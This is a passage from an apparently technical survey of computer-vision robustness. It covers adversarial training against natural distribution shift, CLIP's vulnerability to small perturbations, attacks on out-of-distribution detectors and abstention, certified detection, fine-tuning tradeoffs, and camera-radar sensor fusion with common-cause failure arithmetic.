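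Frequency can't be the whole explanation, however. Yin and colleagues also made "fog noise", random patterns with the same mix of frequencies as simulated fog, and trained a network on images containing it. This training lowered accuracy in the thickest fog from 74.29 to 46.26 per cent and in the thinnest from 96.06 to 90.90, whereas it should have helped if only frequency mattered. The way fog covers a scene depends on the scene, and random patterns lack that structure. Training with AutoAugment, which applies a varied mixture of image changes, helped with nearly every corruption. Varied training therefore seems safer than training against one type of change when a developer doesn't know what conditions to expect.

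### Why hardened models use the background more

Weather is only one source of natural errors. Networks misclassify many photographs in ImageNet-A because the object is in an unusual place, so a defence that reduced their dependence on the background would be valuable. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) argue in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that adversarial training often increases it.

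They argue that an attacker can use the whole budget to disguise a bird's shape if the model relies only on shape, but must divide the budget if the model also relies on the water behind the bird. The background is a spurious feature and a less reliable guide than the shape, but an attacker who is also disguising the shape has less budget left to alter it. The larger the budget, the more useful the background becomes to the model.

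Moayeri and colleagues prove this for a linear model, which predicts a number Y by multiplying each feature in X by a weight in θ and adding the results. If the attacker has a budget ε in the ℓp norm, the adversarial loss is

L = E[(|Y − ⟨X, θ⟩| + ε‖θ‖_q)²], with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The first term is the model's ordinary error, and the second is the most an attacker can add to it. When the features follow a Gaussian distribution, the loss becomes

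L = c₂σ_θ² + (c₁σ_θ + ε‖θ‖_q)²,

where σ_θ² is the model's mean squared error without an attack, c₁ is √(2/π), or about 0.80, and c₂ is 1 − c₁², or about 0.36. Adversarial training therefore accepts some extra ordinary error if that makes ‖θ‖_q small enough.

A two-feature example shows what this does. Let the shape and the background both equal +1 for water birds and −1 for land birds in every training image. One model gives the shape a weight of 1 and ignores the background. Another gives each a weight of 0.5. Their predictions on the training images are identical, but an attacker can shift them by different amounts:

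| Attacker's norm | Shape only | Shape and background |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | ε | 0.5ε |
| ℓ2 | ε | 0.71ε |
| ℓ∞ | ε | ε |

Training against ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks favours a model that uses both the bird's shape and the background over one that uses shape alone. When a water bird appears on land, the two features cancel out and the first model cannot classify the bird, while the shape-only model still classifies it correctly.

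An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by the full ε at once, so adding the background brings no protection. But if the background signal were stronger, say +3 or −3, a model could rely on it alone with a weight of a third, and the attacker could shift the model's output by only ε/3.

Moayeri and colleagues then tested twenty hardened networks, trained on ImageNet with two designs (ResNet-18 and ResNet-50), two norms and five budgets. They compared these with ordinary networks of the same designs on five benchmarks. Four of them separate the object from its surroundings:

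| Benchmark | Test | Hardened against ℓ2 | Hardened against ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | Replace each background with one from a random class | 9 of 10 lost more accuracy than the ordinary network | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | Put water birds on land and land birds on water | 10 of 10 lost more | 6 of 10 |
| RIVAL10 | Add noise to the object or to the background | Object mattered relatively less | Object mattered relatively less |
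| Salient ImageNet-1M | Add noise to the object's key regions or elsewhere | Key regions mattered relatively less | No such effect |

In one of the largest effects, random backgrounds lowered accuracy on ImageNet-9 by 9.7 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50 and by 18.9 per cent for one adversarially trained with a large ℓ2 budget.

The fifth benchmark was ObjectNet, the set of household photographs. Hardened networks lost more accuracy on it than their lower accuracy on ordinary images would predict, but not on ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted images. The researchers attribute the difference to backgrounds, since blur and noise leave the usual background in place, while ObjectNet shows objects against unusual ones, such as a kitchen floor. But ObjectNet also changes the angle and position of objects, so this comparison is less direct than the other four. The ImageNet-C result may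 also combine gains on noisy images with losses on foggy ones.

In line with the theory, the evidence is strong for ℓ2 hardening and much weaker for ℓ∞ hardening, where five or six cases out of ten could easily be due to chance.

Spurious features can also make a network more resistant to attack. The researchers trained networks on CIFAR-10 photographs with a slight tint, usually red for half of the classes and green for the others. The more reliably the tint matched the class, the better the network withstood attacks, provided the tint still matched at test time. A security team that measured only resistance to attack would have preferred the networks trained with the most reliable tint, even though the tint was a spurious feature.

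### When small changes reduce that reliance

Newer work finds conditions under which the effect disappears or reverses. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) studied a linear classifier with two features. One always indicates the right class, and the other, the spurious feature, does so only in a certain share of training examples. They trained the classifier, attacked the training data with small adversarial perturbations, trained a second classifier on the attacked data, and compared the two on a balanced test where the spurious feature carried no information.

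ℓ2 attacks generally made the second classifier worse or brought no consistent gain. But ℓ∞ attacks often made it better when the spurious correlation was moderate. When the correlation was extreme, they helped only if the useful feature separated the classes more clearly than the spurious one did.

As a rough illustration, suppose the shape measures +2 or −2 and always matches the right class, while a background of the same strength matches it in 70 per cent of training images. The average signal towards the right answer is then 2 from the shape and 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8 from the background. An ℓ∞ attacker who shifts both by 0.2 reduces these to 1.8 and 0.6. The shape loses a tenth of its signal and the background loses a quarter, so the second classifier should rely more on the shape.

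If the background measures +3 or −3 and its sign matches the label in 95 per cent of images, its average signal is 2.7. The attack lowers that by only 7 per cent, so the background becomes relatively more useful than before.

These results qualify Moayeri and colleagues' argument more than they contradict it, since both groups find that ℓ2 hardening is riskier and that a strong background signal makes ℓ∞ hardening risky too. The results are also hard to apply. Wang and colleagues checked their theory only on artificial data with two features, and they acknowledge that nobody has a good way to measure how separable features are in real photographs. The developer of a gun detector could estimate how often guns appear next to hands in the training images, but would find it much harder to work out whether the network recognises the hand more easily than the gun.

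### Hardening a model that has already learned from the web

Most of these experiments used networks trained only on ImageNet. Developers now often start from a model such as OpenAI's CLIP, which learned by matching web images to their captions, and make it more robust through adversarial fine-tuning, a short period of extra training on attacked images. One version, which needs no labels, trains the model to represent an attacked image in nearly the same way that the original CLIP represented the clean image.

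*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) audited 22 models that handle both images and text, including six hardened versions of CLIP. The hardened models averaged 34.17 per cent on ImageNet-A, below ordinary CLIP. They also did worse on photographs of objects with misleading text attached, such as a handwritten label naming something else, averaging 31.6 per cent. Such text can be there by accident, like a slogan on a shirt, or added by an attacker, so this weakness can lead to both natural and adversarial failures.

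Heat maps suggest that fine-tuning did not remove the models' reliance on text. Ordinary CLIP's attention was concentrated on the text instead of the object. The hardened versions' attention was spread more evenly, but they still responded to the text. Fine-tuning against tiny pixel changes provides little training signal against relying on written labels, because changes that small cannot add a label to an image.

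The size of the loss is uncertain. Jia and colleagues show ordinary CLIP's scores in a chart without exact figures, and they average over families of models that differ in size. On ImageNet-A, the smallest version of one recent model scores 30 points below the largest. The two families had similar accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images, so model size is a less likely explanation, but this doesn't rule it out. A better test would compare each CLIP model before and after fine-tuning.

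Google's SigLIP 2 family performed best overall, though Jia and colleagues did not describe it as adversarially hardened. They suggest that it benefited from more varied training data, as the models trained on large collections had in 2020.

### Versions that do help

Training on attacked images has sometimes improved accuracy on natural ones. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) introduced AdvProp, which trains a network on both clean and attacked images. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale internal signals using the average and spread of the images they process. Attacked images have a different average and spread from clean ones, so mixing the two makes the rescaling wrong for both. AdvProp therefore gives the network a second set of these layers for attacked images only, while all other weights learn from both kinds.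 The developer discards the second set after training.

AdvProp raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large network, by 0.7 points on ordinary ImageNet images and 7.0 points on ImageNet-A, and improved its ImageNet-C score by 6.5 points. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports similar gains for the smaller ResNet-50: 0.8 points on ordinary images, 6.5 on ImageNet-C and 6.0 on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects.

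The model's higher accuracy on ordinary images would predict most of its gain on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues found that, for networks better than ResNet-50, each extra point on ordinary images came with at least eight on ImageNet-A because of how its makers filtered the photographs. At that rate, the 0.7-point gain on ordinary images corresponds to about 5.6 of the 7.0 points. The benefit on ImageNet-R is more convincing, because Taori and colleagues measured an effective robustness of +7.5 points there for an AdvProp model. AdvProp improves accuracy, but a developer shouldn't assume that it also stops attackers, because the finished model uses only the layers that processed clean images.

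Ordinary hardening can help on ImageNet-R too. One network that combined PGD training with layers designed to remove noise had an effective robustness of +22.7 points and a relative robustness of +5.7, which means it beat its undefended version. Yin and colleagues' account offers a plausible reason. A painting of a dog has the dog's outline but the texture of brush strokes, so a network that ignores fine detail loses little useful information and isn't misled by the brush strokes.

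Pyramid adversarial training, designed for vision transformers, alters training images at several scales at once, from single pixels to large blocks. The coarse changes look more like shading or uneven light than pixel noise does. *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (2023) describes a version that learns one pattern to add to all images instead of computing a new one for each. This version was up to 70 per cent faster, with similar gains in ordinary accuracy, and it also improved accuracy on shifted data.

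Robey and colleagues went further and replaced the pixel changes altogether. They trained a second network, G, to turn a clear photograph into one with snow, rain or different lighting, using unlabelled pictures of both conditions. A setting δ controls how the result looks. Their training problem is the usual one with x + δ replaced by G(x, δ):

min over w of E[ max over δ of L(G(x, δ), y; w) ].

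Adversarial training can also search for the snowfall that most increases the model's loss, instead of the pixel pattern that does. In the simplest version, the developer generates several random snowy copies of each batch and trains on the copy with the highest loss.

The experiment used images of road signs with five levels of bad conditions. G learned from clear and level 2 images, and the classifiers were then tested on level 5, the most severe. Unlike the new method, the two rival methods used labelled level 2 images.

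| Level 5 condition | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training with G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 60.9% | 61.8% | 70.7% |
| Haze | 47.5% | 53.4% | 70.1% |
| Rain | 66.9% | 60.5% | 74.8% |
| Loss of colour | 78.8% | 64.9% | 89.4% |

Adversarial training helped in haze, made little difference in snow, and did harm in the other two conditions. The gain in haze was much larger at level 3, from 55.2 to 83.8 per cent. The haze result is surprising given the losses in fog on CIFAR-10, and possibly arose because these networks had trained on hazy signs as well as attacked ones. Whatever the cause, developers can't assume that adversarial training will have the same effect on similar weather in another dataset.

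Training with G was the best of the three in every row, but it requires someone to know the condition in advance and collect pictures of it. A developer can do this for snow, but nobody at Thule could have done it for the moon. G may also produce unrealistic snow, and the classifier then learns to handle the wrong thing. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) includes work on proving that a network's answer stays the same across a range of real-world changes, such as weather. This would cover far larger changes than those within a small ball of pixel values. As with G, such a proof holds only as far as the mathematical model of the change is accurate.

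The successful methods either include clean images in training, as AdvProp does, or search over changes that resemble those in the test. Defences that do neither tend to reduce accuracy on natural images, except where the natural change happens to suit them, as with paintings.

### Ordinary errors that a hardened model avoids

A hardened model can be less accurate overall than an ordinary model and still correctly classify some natural images that the ordinary model gets wrong. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted such cases among the 50,000 unaltered images in the ImageNet validation set, comparing an ordinary ResNet-50 with one hardened against ℓ2 perturbations of up to 1.

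| | Hardened model right | Hardened model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model right | 33,071 | 5,002 |
| Ordinary model wrong | 2,140 | 9,787 |

The hardened model corrects 18 per cent of the ordinary model's errors but introduces more than twice as many new ones as it corrects. Stronger hardening worsens this ratio. With a budget of 3, 1,807 images go from wrong to right and 8,463 go from right to wrong. Each of 17 hardened models of several designs introduced more errors than it corrected.

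Zhang and colleagues argue that fine details, which they call "natural jammers", cause the ordinary model's errors on the 2,140 images. With the finest detail removed, the model classified 31.8 per cent of the images correctly. Pasting the detail into other images transferred the wrong label just 0.17 per cent of the time, so its effect depends on its original setting.

The count is weaker evidence for this idea because any two imperfect models will each get some images right that the other gets wrong. Repeating the comparison with two ordinary networks trained from different random starting points would show how many of the 2,140 cases are related to hardening.

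Filtering out fine detail would cause far more errors than it corrected. It would correct the classification of about 680 of the 2,140 images, but the ordinary model's accuracy on the 33,071 images that both models had classified correctly would fall to 85.1 per cent, adding about 4,900 errors.

Using the hardened model to check the ordinary one is more promising. If an operator always knew which model's answer to use, accuracy would rise from 76.1 to 80.4 per cent. That choice is difficult because the ordinary model is right in 70 per cent of the cases where exactly one model is right. Choosing the more confident model's answer wouldn't solve the problem either, because the ordinary model's average confidence on the 2,140 images was 52 per cent and the hardened model's was 46. A person could still review images on which the models disagree, but would miss the errors where both models gave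 the same wrong answer.

Small changes to images can also alter which ones a model misclassifies. When Zhang and colleagues cropped 2 per cent from the edges of every image and enlarged the rest to fit, 738 of the 2,140 images left the group that only the hardened model classified correctly, and 873 others joined it. A slight knock to a camera could have a similar effect, so a list of images that a neural network misclassifies may be out of date once the camera moves.

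## Natural-robustness methods tested under attack

Developers can prepare a detector for unusual natural inputs by training it on more varied data, randomly altering the training images, or having it pass unfamiliar inputs to a person. These methods reduce accidental errors but protect much less against an attacker who calculates changes to an image. Several popular versions fail almost completely when those changes are too small to see.

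### CLIP under small changes

CLIP learned from more than 400 million captioned web images. In such a varied collection, the same object appears in many settings and styles, so a background or texture is a less reliable shortcut to the right answer. This probably explains much of CLIP's success on unusual photographs.

*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attacked an ordinary CLIP model (ViT-B/32) with no adversarial hardening. The attack used ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, which lets each colour value change by at most one brightness step.

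| Test images | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.75% | 1.14% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and other renditions) | 65.10% | 6.32% |
| Sketches of ImageNet classes | 39.47% | 5.08% |
| ObjectNet (household objects at odd angles) | 33.28% | 0.12% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fooled ResNet-50) | 29.71% | 0.09% |

On 14 other datasets, the same attack lowered average accuracy from 62.03 to 3.06 per cent. AutoAttack, a stronger test that runs four attacks in turn, lowered it to 0.05 per cent.

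These errors carry over to systems that use CLIP as a component, such as LLaVA, an assistant that answers questions about pictures and uses CLIP to process them. In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a change of at most 2/255 to a photograph of a crane lifting concrete. LLaVA then described a man in camouflage sitting on a lawn mower.

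### Better accuracy without better protection

Versions of CLIP that do better on unusual photographs are no safer under attack. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026) reports ImageNet-A scores of 23.8 per cent for a version built on ResNet-50, 31.1 per cent for ViT-B/32 and 50.6 per cent for ViT-B/16. Under PGD attacks, all three score 0.0 per cent.

All three models are much smaller than recent ones such as PEcore G, so the results don't rule out some benefit at larger scale. But training on hundreds of millions of images has not closed the gap, and accuracy on ImageNet-A can double without any visible gain under attack.

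### Why more data can leave errors nearby

Training lowers the average loss over the images in the training set. An error that almost no natural image would trigger adds almost nothing to that average, so training creates little pressure to remove it, even when the inputs that trigger it are very close to ordinary images.

A model with two kinds of error shows the effect. Natural images vary widely in one direction, such as the amount of background clutter, and the model fails when the clutter is more than two standard deviations above average. Natural images hardly vary in a second direction, a particular pattern of fine detail with a standard deviation of 0.01. The model also fails when that pattern reaches a strength of 0.1, or ten standard deviations.

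Before further training, the model misclassifies about 2.3 per cent of natural images, nearly all because of clutter. Training on more varied data moves the first limit from two standard deviations to three, which cuts the error rate to 0.13 per cent. The second limit stays where it was, because only about one natural image in 10²³ would cross it. An attacker who can add 0.15 of the pattern can still fool the model on almost every image, as before, because the nearest part of the error set has not moved.

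*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of such a direction in CLIP. Attacks restricted to broad patterns of light and dark needed a budget of about 16/255 to do the damage that attacks on finer detail did at 2/255. Fog and shadows mostly change broad patterns, so a model can withstand them and still be very sensitive to fine patterns that a camera would almost never produce. CLIP can't discard all fine detail, because it needs some of it to tell similar objects apart.

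### Augmentation and noise training

Augmentation and noise training teach a model to give the same label despite certain random changes, such as crops, colour shifts or grain. Both help when real inputs vary in similar ways.

Researchers usually score these methods by average accuracy. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust models, that tests with artificial corruptions involve no attacker, while adversarial tests look for the worst case. For example, if exactly one of 20 possible alterations to each image fools the model, average accuracy is 95 per cent, but accuracy against an attacker who can choose the alteration is zero.

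How much noise training helps depends on the attacker. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 and a flat error boundary, the formula that Ford and colleagues used gives these figures for a model that improves from one error in 100 noisy copies to one in a million:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that 100 random attempts cause an error | 63% | 0.01% |
| Distance to the nearest error (ℓ2) | 0.23 | 0.48 |

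Noise training almost eliminates the threat from someone who tries random changes. It also stops a calculated attack limited to an ℓ2 size of 0.3, which would have succeeded before. But changing every value of a 224-by-224 colour image by 1/255 has an ℓ2 size of about 1.5. If the model's sensitivity is spread fairly evenly over the pixels, an attacker can use most of that distance, so the attack succeeds whether the boundary is 0.23 away, as it was before noise training, or 0.48 away, as it is afterwards.

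Heavier noise gives more protection. With a standard deviation of 0.5 and one error in 1,000, the decision boundary would be about 1.5 away. That error rate is hard to reach, since the noise-trained ImageNet network in Ford and colleagues' experiments still misclassified about a third of noisy images.

Noise training worked much better in Kindermans and Staats' experiment with computer-drawn curves, but their network was trained on far more data and simpler images than most detectors, so the result may not hold for photographs.

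Varied data and augmentation can also strengthen adversarial training, which ordinary CLIP does not use. In 2021 the top RobustBench entry for CIFAR-10 combined all three and correctly classified 66.6 per cent of images attacked with perturbations of up to 8/255.

### A weak attack can make a defence look strong

Partial protection is easy to overestimate. Croce and colleagues describe a defence whose developers reported 52.4 per cent accuracy under attack. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5 per cent. One of its four attacks does not use the model's gradient, and it found many errors that the gradient-based attacks missed. This suggested that the gradient was misleading, so the researchers ran the gradient-free attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.4 per cent.

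The same problem affects recent work on CLIP. Xing and colleagues retrained a defence called TGA-ZSR, which uses the text label to direct the model's attention to the relevant parts of an image. It scored 37.93 per cent against ten-step PGD and 0.07 per cent against AutoAttack, both at a perturbation budget of 1/255. In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report 28.89 per cent for the same defence against AutoAttack at the same budget. They trained it on a different dataset and averaged over a slightly different set of tests, but those differences alone seem unlikely to explain so large a gap. Until the gap is explained, neither figure is a safe basis for using the defence.

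Nie and colleagues' own defence calls for similar caution. It blurs each image and checks how much CLIP's internal representation changes. As the blur increases, the representation changes gradually for clean images and for images with random noise of up to 4/255, but abruptly for attacked images, even at 1/255. When the change is large, the defence calculates a correction to the image before classifying it. The defence beat the best earlier method by an average of 18.1 points against a strong version of PGD.

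RobustBench excludes defences that run such a calculation for every input, because they often make the attacker's gradient harder to compute without removing many errors. An attacker who knows about the blur check could also look for changes that survive blurring. These changes would probably have to be larger and more visible, which helps the defender, but the defence should be judged by how well it withstands an attacker who knows the whole procedure.

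### Scoring unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection only has to flag a strange input, not classify it. The simplest method, which the ImageNet-O test also used, relies on the classifier's own confidence. A classifier produces a raw score z for each class, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j).

The maximum-softmax score is the largest of these probabilities. If it is below a threshold, the system treats the input as unfamiliar. With three classes, a typical familiar image might have raw scores of 5, 1 and 0, which give a maximum probability of 98 per cent. An unfamiliar image might have scores of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, which give 40 per cent, so a threshold of 70 per cent would separate the two.

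An attacker can defeat this method in either direction. Raising the strange image's first score from 1.2 to 4.2 lifts its confidence to 93 per cent, so it passes as familiar. Lowering the familiar image's first score from 5 to 1.2 cuts its confidence to 47 per cent, and the system flags it. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, write the two attacks as

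δ = arg max S(x + δ) for a strange input, and δ = arg min S(x + δ) for a familiar one,

where S is the familiarity score and the size of δ must stay within ε. The search is the same one that attackers use against classifiers, with S in place of the loss.

Each direction of attack causes a different kind of harm. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) gives the example of a car that should slow down when fog makes the road look unfamiliar. If an attacker makes the foggy image look familiar, the car doesn't slow down. Making familiar images look unfamiliar could overwhelm the people who review flagged cases or cause a vehicle to stop unnecessarily.

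### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs under attack

Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested seven methods on networks trained on the ten CIFAR-10 classes, with strange images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes. The attack used 40 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255. They measured AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random strange image as stranger than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50 per cent, and a score near zero means the detector ranks almost every such pair backwards.

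| Method | No attack | Familiar images attacked | Strange images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 90.63 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| ATOM | 91.39 | 3.33 | 49.76 | 0.11 |
| TRADES | 71.74 | 57.33 | 58.60 | 44.45 |
| HALO | 83.44 | 66.86 | 67.51 | 48.85 |

Outlier exposure trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the classes when it is shown images from an extra, unrelated set. This works well on natural images because the classifier learns to give low confidence to unfamiliar ones. Under attack, in almost every pair of one outlier and one in-distribution image, the classifier gives the outlier higher confidence.

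ATOM trains on attacked versions of unfamiliar images only, and its results are correspondingly uneven. TRADES, a form of adversarial training for classifiers, holds up better under attack but is much worse at detecting unfamiliar images when there is no attack. Croce and colleagues found a similar tradeoff in RobustBench, where models hardened against ℓ∞ attacks were generally worse than ordinary models at detecting unfamiliar images, while ℓ2-hardened models were about as good.

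HALO, the researchers' own method, trains against both kinds of attack. It scores about seven points lower than outlier exposure on natural images. It still does clearly better than chance when an attacker alters one group, but no better than chance when the attacker can alter both. Even these figures may overstate its robustness, because the attack targeted the entropy of the classifier's probabilities (how evenly they are spread), while the detector used a related but different score. An attack aimed at the exact score might do more damage.

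Stoica and colleagues found that ODIN and PRO, two detectors that alter each input before scoring it, each resist attacks in one direction but remain vulnerable in the other. ODIN slightly alters the input to raise the classifier's confidence, since familiar images usually gain more than strange ones. PRO alters it to lower confidence, since strange images usually lose more.

Their alternative, ROSS, makes many noisy copies of an input and scores each one. It calculates the median score m and the spread s, measured as the typical distance from the median. The final score is

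min(t, m) + max(0, m − t) × (1 + λ/s),

where t is a cut-off that 95 per cent of familiar images exceed and λ sets the size of the bonus for stability. With t = 0.6 and λ = 0.05, an input with a median of 0.8 and a spread of 0.02 scores 1.3. One with the same median and a spread of 0.1 scores 0.9, because its familiarity depends on exact pixel values.

ROSS works with existing models and improved AUROC under attack by up to 40 points over earlier methods. More noise increases protection but lowers performance on unaltered images. Random noise also makes attacks harder to compute, which is why RobustBench excludes randomised models too. The size of ROSS's improvement therefore depends partly on how well the attack allowed for the noise.

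### Abstaining when unsure

Operators often use a classifier's confidence score to decide when a person should take over. This can work well on difficult natural images, because classifiers are often less confident when they are about to make a mistake. However, *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) reports that attacks on CLIP frequently make the model both less accurate and more confident.

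The usual attack is likely to produce confident wrong answers. It raises the loss −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct class. This loss can keep rising after the model's answer has changed, so the attack keeps pushing p towards zero, and a wrong class can end up with nearly all the probability. A rule that sends any answer below 80 per cent confidence to a person would let such an answer through.

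Hardened models, by contrast, tend to be underconfident. This was true of most networks in RobustBench hardened against ℓ∞ attacks, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 21 percentage points, compared with 4 for an ordinary network. If the review threshold stayed the same, these models would send many correct answers for review. Rescaling the confidence values narrows the gap but does not close it.

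### Certifying that a strange input stays strange

Some methods prove a limit on how high an attacker can push a classifier's confidence on an input unlike its training data. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) does this with interval bound propagation, which passes a range of possible values through the network instead of a single image.

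A classifier with two inputs and two classes shows how a limit on an attacker's changes also limits the confidence they can produce. The inputs are 0.6 and 0.3 and their weights are 2 and −1, so the difference between the classes' raw scores is 2 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.9, which gives a confidence of 71 per cent. If an attacker can move each input by up to 0.03, the difference can rise by at most 2 × 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.09, to 0.99, so confidence cannot exceed 73 per cent. A system that flags any input with confidence below 75 per cent will therefore flag this one whatever the attacker does within that budget.

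In a deep network the ranges widen at every layer, because the calculation assumes every unit takes its worst value at once, even when no single image could produce that combination. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore train the network to keep the upper limit low. They report that it loses little accuracy, unlike most certified classifiers. The task is easier in one respect, because the network has to give low confidence to everything near a strange image but doesn't have to classify it correctly.

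The protection is narrow. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) describes a later method that also limits confidence around strange inputs but deliberately leaves out attacks on familiar ones, so an attacker could still alter a familiar input to trigger a false warning. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) concluded that certified detectors could not compete with adversarially trained ones at an attack budget of 8/255. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) extends certificates to standard detectors by adding noise to the input and removing it with an image-generating model. No certificate helps if the network confidently misclassifies a strange input that nobody has altered.

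### How the two kinds of robustness change during fine-tuning

Most developers adapt an existing model to their own task by fine-tuning it on new images, but ordinary fine-tuning leaves CLIP nearly as vulnerable to attack as before. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it on unaltered images from Tiny-ImageNet, a small version of ImageNet. Its average accuracy on 15 other datasets fell from 52.72 per cent to 6.62 per cent under a 100-step PGD attack at 1/255.

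*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) measured how robustness changes during fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned a vision transformer, pretrained on 14 million ImageNet images, using seven methods and six datasets, which produced 231 models. Some methods adjusted every weight, while others adjusted only a small part of the network. The researchers tested the models throughout training, as often as every 50 steps at first, with a 15-step PGD attack at 1/255.

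On Caltech256, a collection of images of everyday objects, ordinary accuracy reached about 90 per cent within 1,000 steps for four of the methods. Accuracy under attack rose to about 25 per cent at around step 400, then fell to about 10 per cent by the end. A developer who tracked only ordinary accuracy would have missed this decline.

Accuracy on shifted images followed a different pattern, rising along with ordinary accuracy and then levelling off, with only a slight decline later. The researchers measured it by fine-tuning models on one visual style, such as clip art, and testing them on others, such as photographs.

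Li and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which a classifier combines many weak clues. Each clue has an average of +η for one class and −η for the other, with random variation of standard deviation 1. The average of d clues identifies the class 99 per cent of the time if

η = 2.33/√d.

With 10,000 clues, the average signal in each clue, η, is only 0.023. An attacker who shifts every clue by 0.047 in the wrong direction, about a twentieth of its natural variation, reverses the average signal and cuts accuracy from 99 to 1 per cent. If fine-tuning makes a model use more such clues, the model can become both more accurate and easier to attack. A change of style does much less harm because it needn't push all the clues in the wrong direction together.

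The paper also uses this model to predict which fine-tuning methods are safer, but that step contains a mistake. It represents full fine-tuning as doubling the weight of every clue and concludes that each clue can then be weaker. Doubling every weight can't have that effect, because it leaves all the classifier's answers unchanged. The experiments are better evidence than this prediction of which methods are safer.

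No method was best on every test. Li and colleagues scored seven methods by how well each combined accuracy with resistance to attack over the course of training. Compacter, which adds small trainable modules inside the network, came first on the three harder datasets, but it led BitFit, which adjusts only the network's bias terms, by just 0.01 on each (0.34 against 0.33 on Caltech256, for example). Full fine-tuning had the highest accuracy on shifted images, at about 73 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for training only the final layer. But it scored below the seven-method average on all five datasets used for the attack tests, so a team that chose it for its accuracy on shifted images would have chosen poorly for resisting attack.

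## Sensor fusion under bad conditions and under attack

Retraining a detector's network can't recover what its camera fails to capture, so engineers can also add a sensor that works on a different principle, such as radar, which copes well with darkness, glare and fog. Sensor fusion combines the readings of several sensors into one judgement. It works best when the sensors fail for different reasons, but bad weather and attackers can make them fail together, and faulty software can leave their detections unused.

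### Early, intermediate and late fusion

Imagine a lorry that has stopped on a foggy motorway. The camera image is almost uniformly grey, while the radar receives a clear echo from 50 metres ahead. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, describe three stages at which software can combine the two:

- Early fusion joins the raw readings, or simple features of them, at the start. The software might add the radar's distances to the image as a fourth layer beside red, green and blue, and pass everything to one network.
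- Intermediate fusion gives each sensor its own network, which turns the readings into features. Another part of the system then merges the features, often on a map of the scene as viewed from above.
- Late fusion keeps the sensors apart until near the end. The camera's detector might report an empty road and the radar's detector an object at 50 metres, and a rule or a small network then decides between them.

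Early and intermediate fusion can detect a target by combining two clues, such as a faint outline and a faint echo, that are each too weak alone. Late fusion by fixed rules loses some of these clues but is easier to manage. As Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, developers can replace one sensor's model without rebuilding the rest, trace mistakes more easily, and write safety rules directly into the system. The officers who compared radar with infrared satellites during early-warning false alarms were in effect doing late fusion by hand.

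The fusion rule matters as much as the number of sensors. Suppose two sensors each miss one target in 1,000 and give a false alarm in one empty scene in 1,000, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Misses per million targets | False alarms per million empty scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Use one sensor | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Report a target if either sensor detects it | 1 | 1,999 |
| Report a target only if both sensors detect it | 1,999 | 1 |

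A second sensor can therefore almost eliminate either misses or false alarms, but a simple rule can't do both. A car that brakes whenever either sensor detects something will rarely hit an obstacle, but it will brake for no reason almost twice as often as a car with one sensor.

### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

The figure of one miss in a million depends on independence. Reliability engineers often allow for common-cause failures by assuming that a fraction β of each sensor's misses comes from a cause that affects both sensors at once. If each sensor misses a share q of targets, the chance that both miss the same target is

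P(both miss) = βq + ((1 − β)q)².

The first term covers misses from a shared cause, and the second covers separate misses that happen to coincide. With q = 0.001 and β = 0.05, the first term is 50 in a million and the second is 0.9 in a million, so both sensors miss about 51 targets in a million.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Targets that both sensors miss, per million |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
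| 1% | 11 |
| 5% | 51 |
| 20% | 201 |
| 100% | 1,000 |

A third sensor that shares the same weakness barely helps, because it does not reduce the 50 in a million. Making both sensors ten times more accurate cuts the total from 51 in a million to about 5. If their errors were fully independent, the same improvement would cut the total a hundredfold. At these error rates, an engineer gains more from finding and removing the common cause than from buying another sensor of the same kind.

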